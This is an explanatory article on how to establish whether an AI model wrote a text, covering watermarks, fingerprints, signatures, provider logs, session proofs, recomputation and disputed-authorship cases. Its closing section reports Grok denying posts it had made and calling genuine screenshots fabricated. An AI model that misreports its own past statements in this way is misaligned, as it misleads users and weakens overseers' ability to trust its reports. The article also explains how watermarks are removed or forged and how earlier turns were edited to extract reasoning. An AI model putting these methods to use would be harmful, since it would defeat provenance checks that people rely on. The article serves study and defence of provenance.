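A single reply from a model with SynthID-Text looks normal, but many replies to the same prompt can reveal consistent biases in word choice that come from the key. Christ, Gunn and Zamir first proposed a cryptographically undetectable watermark, which would hide these biases too, because no feasible computation could distinguish marked from unmarked text without the key. Anyone who rewrites the text can still destroy such a watermark.

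All these schemes work outside the neural network, and the model never receives the key. Claude therefore can't check a pasted text for its own watermark unless someone gives it access to the detector.

### A fingerprint in the activations

Ardoin and colleagues' method falls between watermarking and self-recognition. They steer the model by adding a fixed random vector in a middle layer at every token, to strengthen the traces of authorship that their classifier had found in a model's activations. The vector acts as a key, and 99.7% of its entries are zero, which helps preserve the quality of the text.

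To find the source of a text, the researchers run it through the same model without steering and record the activations in that layer. A small classifier predicts from each token's activations which vector was used, and a majority vote across the tokens determines the result. This differs from asking the model whether it wrote the text, because the classifier makes the identification.

The reported accuracy of over 98% applies to the larger of the models tested. When two copies of Llama-3.1-8B each wrote with a different vector, the classifier identified the copy with an F1 score of 99.1%. For copies of Llama-3.2-1B, the score was about 84% to 85%. Accuracy also fell as the number of candidate vectors grew.

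After an automatic tool had paraphrased the marked texts, this fingerprint was easier to detect than the watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Its score fell slightly when the researchers also paraphrased the human-written texts, because the detector then wrongly flagged some of them as marked.

The method needs access to the model's activations, so for a closed model only the provider could use it. Its error rates are estimated from examples, not calculated from a formula like the one for z, so they might not hold for other kinds of text. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reserves "fingerprint" for traces a model leaves without a key. By that definition, the steered version is a watermark, although its detector relies on the same activations as self-recognition.

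### Short and predictable texts

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text, because the surplus of favored tokens grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only with √T. If 45% of tokens are favored, as in the example above, a text of 200 tokens has a z of 6.5, but one of 50 tokens has a z of only 3.3, which is below the threshold.

Published detection rates vary widely even at the same length:

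| Watermark and text | Tokens | False-alarm rate | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues, news-style text by OPT-1.3B | 200 | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| Open SynthID-Text, answers by Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 1% | 39% |
| The same | 400 | 1% | 56–59% |
| textGrain, psychology texts by an OpenAI model | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| The same | 400 | 1% | about 95% |

The textGrain figures are OpenAI's own, reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The table doesn't show which scheme is best. Kirchenbauer and colleagues strongly biased the model's probabilities, which makes the watermark easier to detect. OPT-1.3B also has no chat training, and chat models usually give their top word choices higher probability, so they are probably harder to watermark. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector, although Google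 also provides one trained on examples.

Code is particularly hard to mark because small changes can break it. Nemecek and colleagues report near-chance AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for SynthID-Text on the two models' programs, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. OpenAI says detection is also substantially worse for mathematics.

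In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", where there is only one good next token, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Similarly, if Claude corrects only the grammar of a human essay, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected.

### Editing, translation and unmarked models

Modest editing can hide a watermark. In one test, OpenAI detected textGrain's watermark in 92% of 400-token texts. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered detection to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

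Detection falls so fast because each changed word also affects the words after it. If the watermark combines its key with the four preceding tokens, a detector gets the right value only where a token and all four before it are unchanged. If someone replaces a random 10% of tokens, 59% of positions meet that condition (0.9^5). If they replace 25%, only 24% do. A watermark that uses one preceding token survives editing better, but an outsider can learn its pattern more easily.

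Watermarks are easier to detect after editing when the text is longer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that in a strongly marked text of 1,000 tokens, even the worst possible 200 changes would leave z at 6.3. A claim that a watermark "survives light editing" is therefore hard to interpret without the text's length and the detection threshold.

Paraphrasing a text with a second model removes much of its watermark, and translating it destroys the watermark. If Claude does the translating, the new text carries Claude's watermark, whoever wrote the original. In theory, someone who can judge the quality of a text and keep generating rewrites can eventually remove any watermark that preserves quality. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, therefore treat strong protection against determined removal as impossible and propose that providers instead certify how well their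 detectors work under stated conditions. A tool that claimed to remove Claude's watermark collected over 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

A text may also never have had a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks its words and can leave the watermark out. Kimi K3's texts may read like Claude's, but they probably would not carry Claude's watermark. However, a model trained on watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace of the mark. This could help a provider show that a competitor distilled its model, but it also means that a text with a trace of the mark may have come from another model trained on the provider's output.

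### Forged marks and public detectors

Spoofing means putting a provider's watermark on text that the provider's model did not write. Because the key biases word choice in a consistent way, an outsider who collects enough of a model's replies may learn to imitate some watermarks without seeing the key. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on published schemes, but nobody outside the companies can measure how well the deployed versions resist them.

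A watermark that survives light editing also survives small edits that change the meaning, such as altering an important figure or adding the word "not". The detector would then correctly find the mark in a text containing a statement the model never made. A watermark is therefore evidence about a passage as a whole and cannot confirm that the model wrote a particular sentence.

A public detector would let anyone check a text but would also give forgers feedback on their attempts. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* They found that a public detector makes forgery possible, but helps people remove a watermark only when they make few changes, since ordinary rephrasing already removes it with less loss of quality. They propose splitting the key in two, releasing one half in a public detector and keeping the other private. A forger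 can then imitate only the public half, so the provider can recognize a forgery by its strong public signal and weak private one.

Other designs let anyone verify a mark that only the provider can create. One approach hides a digital signature in the wording, with error correction for passages where the model has little choice of words. Another keeps the key secret but provides a mathematical proof that the provider ran its detector correctly. *DHMark* (2026) proposes another such scheme and claims only that it shows a text contains evidence authorized by the provider. The scheme does not show that the whole document is unaltered.

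### Who marks text and who can check it

The three largest American developers began or extended watermarking in 2026, mainly because EU law now requires machine-readable marks on generated text. As of late 2026, their policies differ considerably:

| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of all 19 Claude models it lists, worldwide, with exceptions for older models | Eligible organizations, such as regulators, police, media, researchers and educational institutions, and some companies |
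| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text if the developer turns the watermark on | Researchers and expert organizations that OpenAI approves |
| Google | Text from the Gemini app and API | Nobody outside Google, for text from its hosted models |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's detector as in private preview. The watermark covers Claude's own apps and Claude models on other companies' cloud services. Six older models, including Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choices are.

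OpenAI started rolling out text watermarking in October 2026 and said it would not make it a global default at launch. Its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without revealing the user or the conversation. OpenAI says it has kept the detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or raise false alarms.

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app since 2024, but its position on API text was unclear until August 2026. In a developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a company representative first said that API text had no watermark, then corrected this after checking with colleagues. Google's public SynthID checker accepts images, video and audio but not text. The open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys.

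About 190 organizations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, but a signature does not show that a company watermarks its text. Companies that watermark text use their own methods and keys. There is no shared detector, so an editor checking a text from an unknown source would need access to each company's detector.

Outsiders have trouble confirming even that a model has a watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tested Claude for one by asking it to finish sentences with one of several words. If the watermark uses a fixed key, the tokens just before the choice should favor the same word each time. A published test based on this idea found no sign of a watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model's text is watermarked.

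The test may have examined text that carried no watermark. SynthID-Text doesn't use the key when the same preceding tokens recur within a reply. If Anthropic's version also counts tokens in the user's prompt, it would leave the model's choice unmarked whenever the model copied those tokens. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on an open model whose watermark he controlled.

He then redesigned the test so that Claude had to put together a 40-digit number itself before choosing a fruit. The share of Fable 5.1's answers that named its most frequent fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not yet list as watermarked, it varied by 7 and 12 points. The result was formally inconclusive because Fable 5.1 refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than for others. The share also varied by 59 points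 for an open model without a watermark.

Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the other two models as marked. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points, and its preferences closely matched Fable 5.1's. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost nothing, which Desyatirikov could not explain. He considers a watermark with shared keys the most likely explanation for the Sonnet and Fable results, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm it.

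### What a found or missing mark means

A found mark and a missing one differ greatly in value as evidence. Suppose that a text of 400 tokens is equally likely to come from a marked model or from elsewhere, and that the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. With OpenAI's detection rates, the chance that the marked model wrote the text is then:

| Situation | If the detector finds a mark | If it finds none |
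|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the text | 99% | 5% |
| Someone has replaced a quarter of the words | 94% | 46% |
| Nobody has edited the text, but a tenth of texts from elsewhere carry a forged mark | 90% | 5% |

A detected watermark supports the claim that a model wrote a text only if watermarks are hard to forge. Editing barely weakens this evidence, but it can remove the watermark, so a missing one is very weak evidence against authorship. It never disproves authorship, since the text may also be too short or predictable to carry a detectable watermark, or come from a model that doesn't use one.

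The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the texts are marked. If only 5% of 10,000 unedited student essays of this length came from the marked model, the detector would correctly flag about 475 and wrongly flag about 95, so one flagged essay in six would be a false alarm. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more marked texts.

Even a genuine watermark doesn't show that the model composed the text. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. If a person had Claude translate an essay they wrote, the translation would be marked even though the ideas and arguments were entirely theirs.

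Detecting the mark also settles only some versions of the question "did you write this?" If Claude models share keys, as Desyatirikov's results suggest, the mark identifies the company but not the model version. Anthropic says that nobody can trace the mark to a person, organization or chat. Outsiders cannot verify this, because a provider could secretly give each customer a different key, as Nemecek and colleagues note. If Anthropic's claim is true, a customer cannot use the mark to prove that Claude wrote a passage to them, or what question it was answering.

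## Signatures, logs and recomputation

A watermark can link a text to a company, but a customer who wants to prove what a chatbot told them needs evidence of that particular exchange. A digital signature, the provider's log or a rerun of the model can supply it. A signature would give the clearest proof at almost no cost. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already cryptographically seal parts of their models' output, but mainly the reasoning, and only the companies can check the seals.

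### One signed exchange

Signing starts with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit code. In hexadecimal, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

The signer then combines the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In RSA, one of the oldest schemes, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d:

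signature = hash^d mod n

The signature is valid if signature^e mod n = hash

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. In a toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a text with a hash of 4 gets the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. The checker computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches. If someone changes the text so that its hash becomes 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. Anyone can work out d by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice.

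Suppose that a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a laptop, and the model replies, "You have thirty days." The provider could sign the exchange in three steps:

1. Its software puts the prompt, the reply, the model version and the time into one record with a fixed format.
2. It computes the hash of the record.
3. It signs the hash with the private key and sends the signature along with the reply.

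The customer can later show the record and the signature to the shop's manager, who computes the hash again and uses the provider's public key to check the signature against it. The check fails if the customer has changed "thirty" to "sixty", but also if a word processor has converted the quotation marks.

A valid signature proves that this key signed this record. It doesn't show that the shop accepts returns for thirty days, or that the model had settled on that answer before writing it. The manager must also trust the provider, whose software could sign a reply that no model wrote or attach a false time. Anyone who copies the private key can also forge records that pass the check.

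A signed reply can still mislead when someone quotes it out of context. The customer might have begun the chat by asking for lines for a comedy sketch. To prevent this, the provider can link every turn to the ones before it:

h(t) = H(h(t − 1), turn t)

Here H is the hash function and h(t) is the code after turn t. A signature on the latest code covers the whole conversation, because changing the first message alters every later code.

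If developers can write assistant turns themselves, a provider that signs the whole conversation would also sign any forged turns in it. The record therefore has to mark which turns the model generated and which arrived with the request. Otherwise, a valid signature could make a forged turn look more credible.

### What the three companies protect

Claude's API attaches a field called "signature" to every block of reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, this field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer sends the block back with the next request, and the API uses the field to verify that Claude generated it. Only Anthropic can perform this check, so the field doesn't help a developer convince anyone else that Claude generated the block. The developer can read only a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and the field doesn't authenticate that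 summary.

For some time, a valid block proved little about the conversation around it. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that the API rejected every edited block but accepted unmodified blocks he reused.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter check for newer models. The API now compares the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages with those that Claude had when it produced the block. If anything differs, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it. The check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic's help article of the same name says that the company added the check to protect against distillation, in which people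 had edited earlier turns to extract Claude's reasoning and train other models on it.

The check also makes transcripts harder to alter, although Anthropic introduced it for another purpose. If a developer rewrites an old assistant turn, the reasoning blocks after it no longer match. But a match shows only that the earlier transcript hasn't changed since Claude read it, not that Claude wrote its assistant turns. Developers can write the opening turns of a conversation themselves. They can also add a turn by another company's model at the end, and Anthropic still treats the earlier reasoning as valid.

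A Claude model can compare a doubtful reply with its own earlier reasoning if it receives that reasoning. Missing reasoning is weak evidence of forgery, since Claude skips reasoning for some simple requests. The API also drops reasoning blocks that the current model can't read, for instance when a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5.

Google's *Thought signatures* explains that Gemini 3 models return signatures, which are encrypted representations of their reasoning, with their responses. The API requires developers to send signatures back only for function calls (the model's requests to run a tool) made since the user's last message. When Gemini makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. Developers can leave out the signatures for ordinary text without causing an error, though later answers may get worse. Google also documents an exemption for calls that Gemini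 did not generate, so an accepted call doesn't prove that Gemini made it.

OpenAI presents its encrypted reasoning as a way to maintain continuity between requests. Only models of the same family can reuse it, so GPT-5.6 Sol can use reasoning from GPT-5.6 Terra but not from a GPT-5.5 model. The encryption doesn't cover the reply, and developers can put their own text in assistant messages here too. At all three companies, a model can therefore receive ordinary assistant text without any cryptographic evidence of who wrote it.

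### Limits on prefilling

Claude models after version 4.5 do not accept prefills, which are unfinished replies for the model to continue, and Anthropic is withdrawing the older models that do. It has retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and deprecated Opus 4.5, and neither model's recommended replacement accepts prefills. Developers who used prefills to control the format of an answer can instead use structured outputs, which force the reply to follow a template.

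Other companies have been more permissive. DeepSeek and Mistral accept an unfinished assistant message, according to *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* in the documentation for LiteLLM, a tool that connects developers to many providers. Nobody can enforce a limit on such messages in an open-weight model, because whoever runs it controls the whole transcript.

A ban on unfinished replies doesn't protect earlier turns. The provider can protect those better by storing the conversation itself, so requests contain no old turns to rewrite. Claude's API can do this in a beta feature called message threads. But a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, long before a customer would complain about a reply.

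### Searching the provider's log

A provider that keeps every reply can search them for a disputed text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, after finding that other methods failed on reworded text. After their model paraphrased the AI texts, one well-known detector caught 4.6% of them instead of 70.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A paraphrase usually keeps the meaning and many of the important words, so a search engine can still find the original. In a database of 15 million generated texts, their search found the originals of 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, and falsely matched 1% of human-written texts.

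Real logs are far larger. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so 15 million replies amount to about nine minutes of traffic. A larger log contains more texts that resemble the one in question by chance, so the provider would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more paraphrases. Exact copies are much easier to find. A provider could store only a 32-byte hash of each reply, about 80 gigabytes a day at that volume, but changing a single comma would then prevent a match.

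A match in the log is more informative than a watermark because the log can also contain the prompt, the account, the model version and the time. These details matter when a model repeats text that someone else wrote. If a student pastes in her own essay and asks Claude to correct the commas, the log will contain nearly the whole essay as Claude's output, but the prompt will show that it came from her. Context is also needed for short, common phrases such as "Thank you for your email", which must appear many times in any large log.

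Logging creates a considerable privacy risk because the provider has to keep everyone's conversations in case someone later disputes one. A public search tool would add to the risk even if it returned only yes or no. An employer who found an unsigned complaint could test whether a chatbot had helped write it, and a lawyer could test guesses about an opponent's draft. Storing hashes instead of texts reduces the damage from a leak, but anyone who can guess the exact text can still confirm that it is in the log.

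Lookup also depends on whether the provider has kept a record of the conversation, which can vary between customers using the same model. Since October 26, 2026, Google has stored Generate Content requests by default for new paid projects, while existing projects keep their earlier setting. Developers can opt out for a single request or a whole project. Paying users of Google's newer Interactions API can retrieve past interactions for 55 days. OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers zero data retention, under which the company doesn't keep the conversations.

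### Shared links and session proofs

Users can give others limited access to the log through a shared chat link, which opens a copy of the conversation on the provider's website. The link is much better evidence than a screenshot, which anyone can alter with an image editor. The reader should open the link and check the web address, because a screenshot of a shared page can be altered too.

A shared page may leave out things that influenced the reply. When OpenAI introduced custom instructions for ChatGPT in 2023, it left them out of shared links, so a reader could not see any standing instructions the user had given the chatbot. The user can also delete the link later. Links can expose more than their owners expect, too. In 2025, many shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in Google searches, and OpenAI removed the option that had allowed this.

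A session proof shows that a website delivered a particular reply, even if the provider doesn't cooperate. The encryption that browsers already use (Transport Layer Security, or TLS) can't show this on its own, because the browser and the server share the secret keys that authenticate the server's messages. The user could have used those keys to forge a reply, so a saved session can't prove to anyone else what the server sent.

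Zhang and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in *DECO* by dividing the browser's key between the user and a second party, often called a notary. The notary helps with the encryption without seeing the content, and neither party can forge the server's messages alone. Afterwards, the user can reveal selected parts of the session, such as one reply, and prove that the server sent them. The open-source project TLSNotary takes a similar approach.

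Revealing only part of a session protects passwords and private messages, but it also lets a user mislead. A user could ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence exactly, then reveal the answer and hide the request. Whoever checks the proof should therefore require the whole exchange, and must trust that the user and the notary did not work together. The user also has to involve the notary during the session. For an old chat, the user could reopen the saved conversation with a notary present, which would show that the website displayed it on that later date.

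### Content credentials for text

Content Credentials are a way to sign published files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains the standard. A company attaches a signed statement to a file, with a hash of the file's content. The statement can also list which program made the file and how someone edited it. Software that opens the file can then check whether the content still matches the hash.

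The method suits photos and PDFs better than text in a chat window, because people usually copy the words without the file. The standard therefore also describes a way to hide the statement in plain text with invisible Unicode characters. Some programs keep these characters when a user pastes the text, but others delete them, and retyping always removes them, so a text without credentials may come from any source. If the characters survive but someone has changed a word, the check fails.

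### Running the model again

In recomputation, someone runs the same model on the same prompt and checks whether it produces the disputed text. This needs no mark and no saved copy of the reply. With random sampling, a second run will usually give different words, so the checker needs to know the random numbers used in the first run or turn the randomness off.

Even without randomness, the two runs may differ. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the numbers can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order depends on the chip and on how many other users' requests the server processes in the same batch. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model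 picks. Everything after that token may then differ too.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He (2025) of Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When he rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower, and one test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

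Providers that don't want to pay this price can use a check that tolerates small differences. Instead of generating a new reply, the checker feeds the disputed text into the model and examines each token in turn, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a shared random seed, the number from which software derives all its random choices. The software can sample a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total:

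token = the v with the highest value of score(v) / T + noise(v)

where T is the temperature and the seed determines the noise. The checker recomputes the totals and measures how far the disputed token falls short of the winner. Suppose that "thirty" beat "sixty" by 7.31 to 7.29 in the original run, but loses by 7.30 to 7.31 in the rerun. A gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 5 could not.

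Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was the same. A run with the wrong seed is very unlikely to match this closely by chance. Even if it produced the same token 80% of the time, because much text is predictable, the chance of at least 98% of 300 tokens matching would be less than one in 10^20, assuming the tokens are independent. The researchers designed the method mainly to catch providers that secretly serve a cheaper version of a model. It distinguished a model with weights compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999 for replies of up to 300 tokens.

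*TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) compares activations instead of tokens. The provider saves a compact code of the largest activation values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker recomputes them. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms across several kinds of chip. The error rate in practice could still be above zero, particularly when someone is trying to fool the check. The method also can't settle a dispute about an old text unless the provider saved the codes at the time of the reply.

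Outsiders can't run these checks on Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT because they lack the weights, the seed, the hidden reasoning and often part of the prompt. Even rough comparisons are getting harder, because Anthropic's newest models reject any temperature other than the default and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. The provider could run the check itself, but the customer would have to trust the result unless it came with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such proofs in *zkLLM* for a model with 13 billion weights, but each took up to 15 minutes.

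A successful rerun shows that the model produces this text under these conditions, not that it produced it for a customer. Anyone with an open-weight model can also write a prompt that makes it repeat a chosen sentence, and the rerun will match perfectly, so the checker has to read the prompt, as with a session proof.

### Comparing the methods

| Evidence | What a positive result proves | Whom the checker must trust | What survives copying |
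|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | Little, since error rates vary greatly with the model and the question | The model | Any copy, but the answer may change with the wording |
| Watermark | The text probably passed through one of the provider's models | The provider and the secrecy of its key | Exact copies and lightly edited long texts |
| Digital signature | This key signed this record | The signer and the secrecy of its key | Exact copies of the whole record with its signature |
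| Sealed reasoning block | The provider's model generated this reasoning | The provider, which alone can check | Only the unmodified block, not the reply |
| Provider's log | The model produced a matching text in a recorded exchange | The provider's record-keeping | Exact copies and many paraphrases |
| Shared chat link | The provider's website displays this conversation | The provider | The link, until someone deletes it |
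| Session proof | The website sent this data | The notary and the website | Exact copies of the revealed data with the proof |
| Content credentials | A named signer vouched for this content | The signer and whoever certified its key | Exact copies that keep the attached or hidden data |
| Recomputation | This model gives this text under these conditions | Whoever runs the model, unless there is a mathematical proof | Exact text with the prompt, seed and settings |

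Signatures and logs complement each other because a customer can keep a signed reply even if the provider deletes its log, and the log can help when someone has copied the words without the signature.

### Why denial is harder to prove

A provider can show that its model wrote a text with one signed record, but to show that none of its models did, it needs evidence about everything they have written. A missing signature doesn't prove that the text came from elsewhere if the provider signs only some replies. Even if it signs all of them, anyone can copy a reply without its signature. The provider can tell people not to rely on unsigned text, but this protects them only if they know to ask for the signature.

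A log gives the provider a better basis for denial, but only if it is complete. Let c be the share of the models' replies still in the log, d the share of logged replies that a search finds, f its false-match rate and p the probability, before the search, that the model wrote the text. If the search finds nothing, then

P(model wrote it | no match) = p(1 − cd) / [p(1 − cd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table uses p = 50%, d = 90% and f = 1%, which is realistic for a paraphrased text by the results of Krishna and colleagues:

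| Share of replies still in the log | Chance the model wrote it, after a match | Chance the model wrote it, after no match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 99% | 16% |
| 50% | 98% | 36% |

Gaps in the log hardly weaken a match as evidence that the model wrote a text, but they quickly make the lack of a match less reliable as evidence that it didn't. Zero-retention customers, expired records and opt-outs create these gaps. If a search finds no match, a log of exact copies could reduce the chance that the model wrote the text to zero, but only if the log is complete and the disputed text is an unaltered copy of the whole reply.

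Others must also believe that the log is complete, and the provider has a motive to delete embarrassing entries. If the provider published a hash of the whole log every day, a log with a later deletion would no longer match the published hash. The provider could still leave a reply out from the start, but if it also gave users a signed receipt for each reply, they could prove the omission. Web browsers rely on a similar arrangement, called Certificate Transparency, to expose improperly issued website certificates.

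Even that arrangement covers only the copies of a model that the provider controls. If someone steals the weights, the log won't include the text they generate. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, no complete log can exist, because anyone with enough computing power can run it privately. Its developer may be able to show that a text didn't come from its own servers, but not that the model never wrote it.

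## Disputes over what a chatbot said, and who answers for it

In disputes over whether a chatbot wrote something, the chatbot's own answer has been weaker evidence than drafts, screenshots and company records, and in several well-known cases that answer was wrong. Courts generally attribute a chatbot's statements to the company behind it, although the company does not always owe damages for them.

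### A class in Texas and a prize story

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught an agriculture class at Texas A&M University–Commerce, copied his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he told the class that he had tested each paper twice and that ChatGPT had responded that it had written all of them. Everyone would get an "X", for incomplete, including some students who had already walked at graduation.

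ChatGPT could not look up the students' chats, and because it answered that it had written every essay, its answers could not separate students who had cheated from those who had not. If it had written a tenth of the essays, a tenth of its answers would have been correct, and the test would not have changed the probability that any given student had cheated. Testing each paper twice added little, since a model that tends to answer yes will usually do so again.

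The individual cases had to be decided on other evidence. One graduate who spoke to The Washington Post had written her essays in Google Docs, which records timestamps, and took that history to a meeting with Mumm. Texas A&M University-Commerce announced that nobody had failed the class, that several students had been cleared and that one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. His admission doesn't show that the test worked, because ChatGPT had given the same answer about everyone else's work. Mumm later reversed his position, according to local radio station KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

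Three years later, readers suspected that Jamir Nazir had used AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize that Granta had published online. The magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that her staff had shown Claude the story and asked whether it was AI-generated, not whether Claude itself had written it. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also listed a few passages, including one about a morning greeting, that seemed too odd for a model to have produced unprompted.

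Rausing called AI the most efficient tool for revealing AI text, apart from human hunches, but added that the critique might itself reflect AI bias. Granta kept the story on its website while the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated.

The Foundation spent a month on its review and used no AI tools, partly because the writers had not consented to having unpublished work put through them. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, by the Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), describes detailed discussions with all the regional winners and an examination of their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. The Foundation was satisfied that none of them had used AI to write the winning stories. Nazir said he had written six or seven drafts with speech-to-text software on his phone, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with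 Commonwealth short story*. Granta ended its partnership with the prize anyway, and Nazir's story later won the overall prize.

Claude had only the finished story, but drafts would not have been conclusive either. A determined cheat could ask a model for rough versions and paste them into a document over several weeks, though that takes planning, and the writer would have to discuss the choices in those drafts convincingly.

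Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was not naive, "but just a few months early", because the best models now rarely mistake human writing for AI text. That is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't fully answer the objection to Granta's method. The prize drew more than 7,800 entries. If people wrote nearly all of them, a detector that wrongly flags one human story in 1,000 would still flag about eight stories by innocent writers. Readers had also singled out Nazir's story because it looked like AI writing to them, and false alarms should be more common among stories picked for that reason than in a broad sample of human texts.

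### Images and videos made with the same company's tools

Chatbots have also failed to recognize images made with their own companies' tools. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a fake photograph of Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker wanted in a corruption case. When people looking for Co asked Google's AI Mode about the photograph, it wrongly identified it as authentic. AFP traced the image to a web developer who had made it with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Gemini also identified as authentic a fake picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that someone had made with Gemini.

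NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested chatbots on videos more systematically. Its analysts made 20 videos of false news events with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the visible logo (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). They asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini two questions about each video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". ChatGPT failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 37 of 40 answers, Grok in 38 and Gemini in 31, counting answers in which the chatbot declined to judge. With the logo in place, ChatGPT failed in only 7.5% of cases, and Gemini in none.

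These are product tests, and they provide very little evidence about whether a language model recognizes its own text. OpenAI owns both Sora and ChatGPT, but the model that reads a user's question did not generate the video. An OpenAI spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this limitation in only 2.5% of the tests.

Gemini did much better with Google's own images. It identified all five that NewsGuard made with Nano Banana Pro, even without the visible logo. By then the Gemini app could check images for Google's SynthID watermark, so it did not have to judge them from their appearance. Five images are too few to show how reliable the tool is, since one that worked only 60% of the time would identify all five about 8% of the time. Still, the difference between Gemini's results on Sora videos and on Google's images is what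 one would expect if access to a detector helps.

### Grok and its deleted posts

The best-documented case of a chatbot disowning its public statements involves Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built and connected to his social network X. In July 2025, a user asked Grok about Musk's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Grok answered in the first person as if it were Musk, then apologized for the slip. Nearly a day later, the original post disappeared. When users asked about it, Grok replied that the screenshots were fabricated and that it did not respond in the first person as Musk. A Spitfire News reporter had a screen recording of the original post (*Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, 2025).

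In 2025, Grok praised Hitler and attacked Jewish people in a series of posts. xAI announced that it was removing "inappropriate" posts (Associated Press, *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler*, 2025). The next day, Grok told users that it had never made antisemitic comments. It gave reporters a more accurate answer, saying that it had no direct access to its post history and could neither confirm nor deny making the comments (CNBC, *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot denies that it praised Hitler*, 2025).

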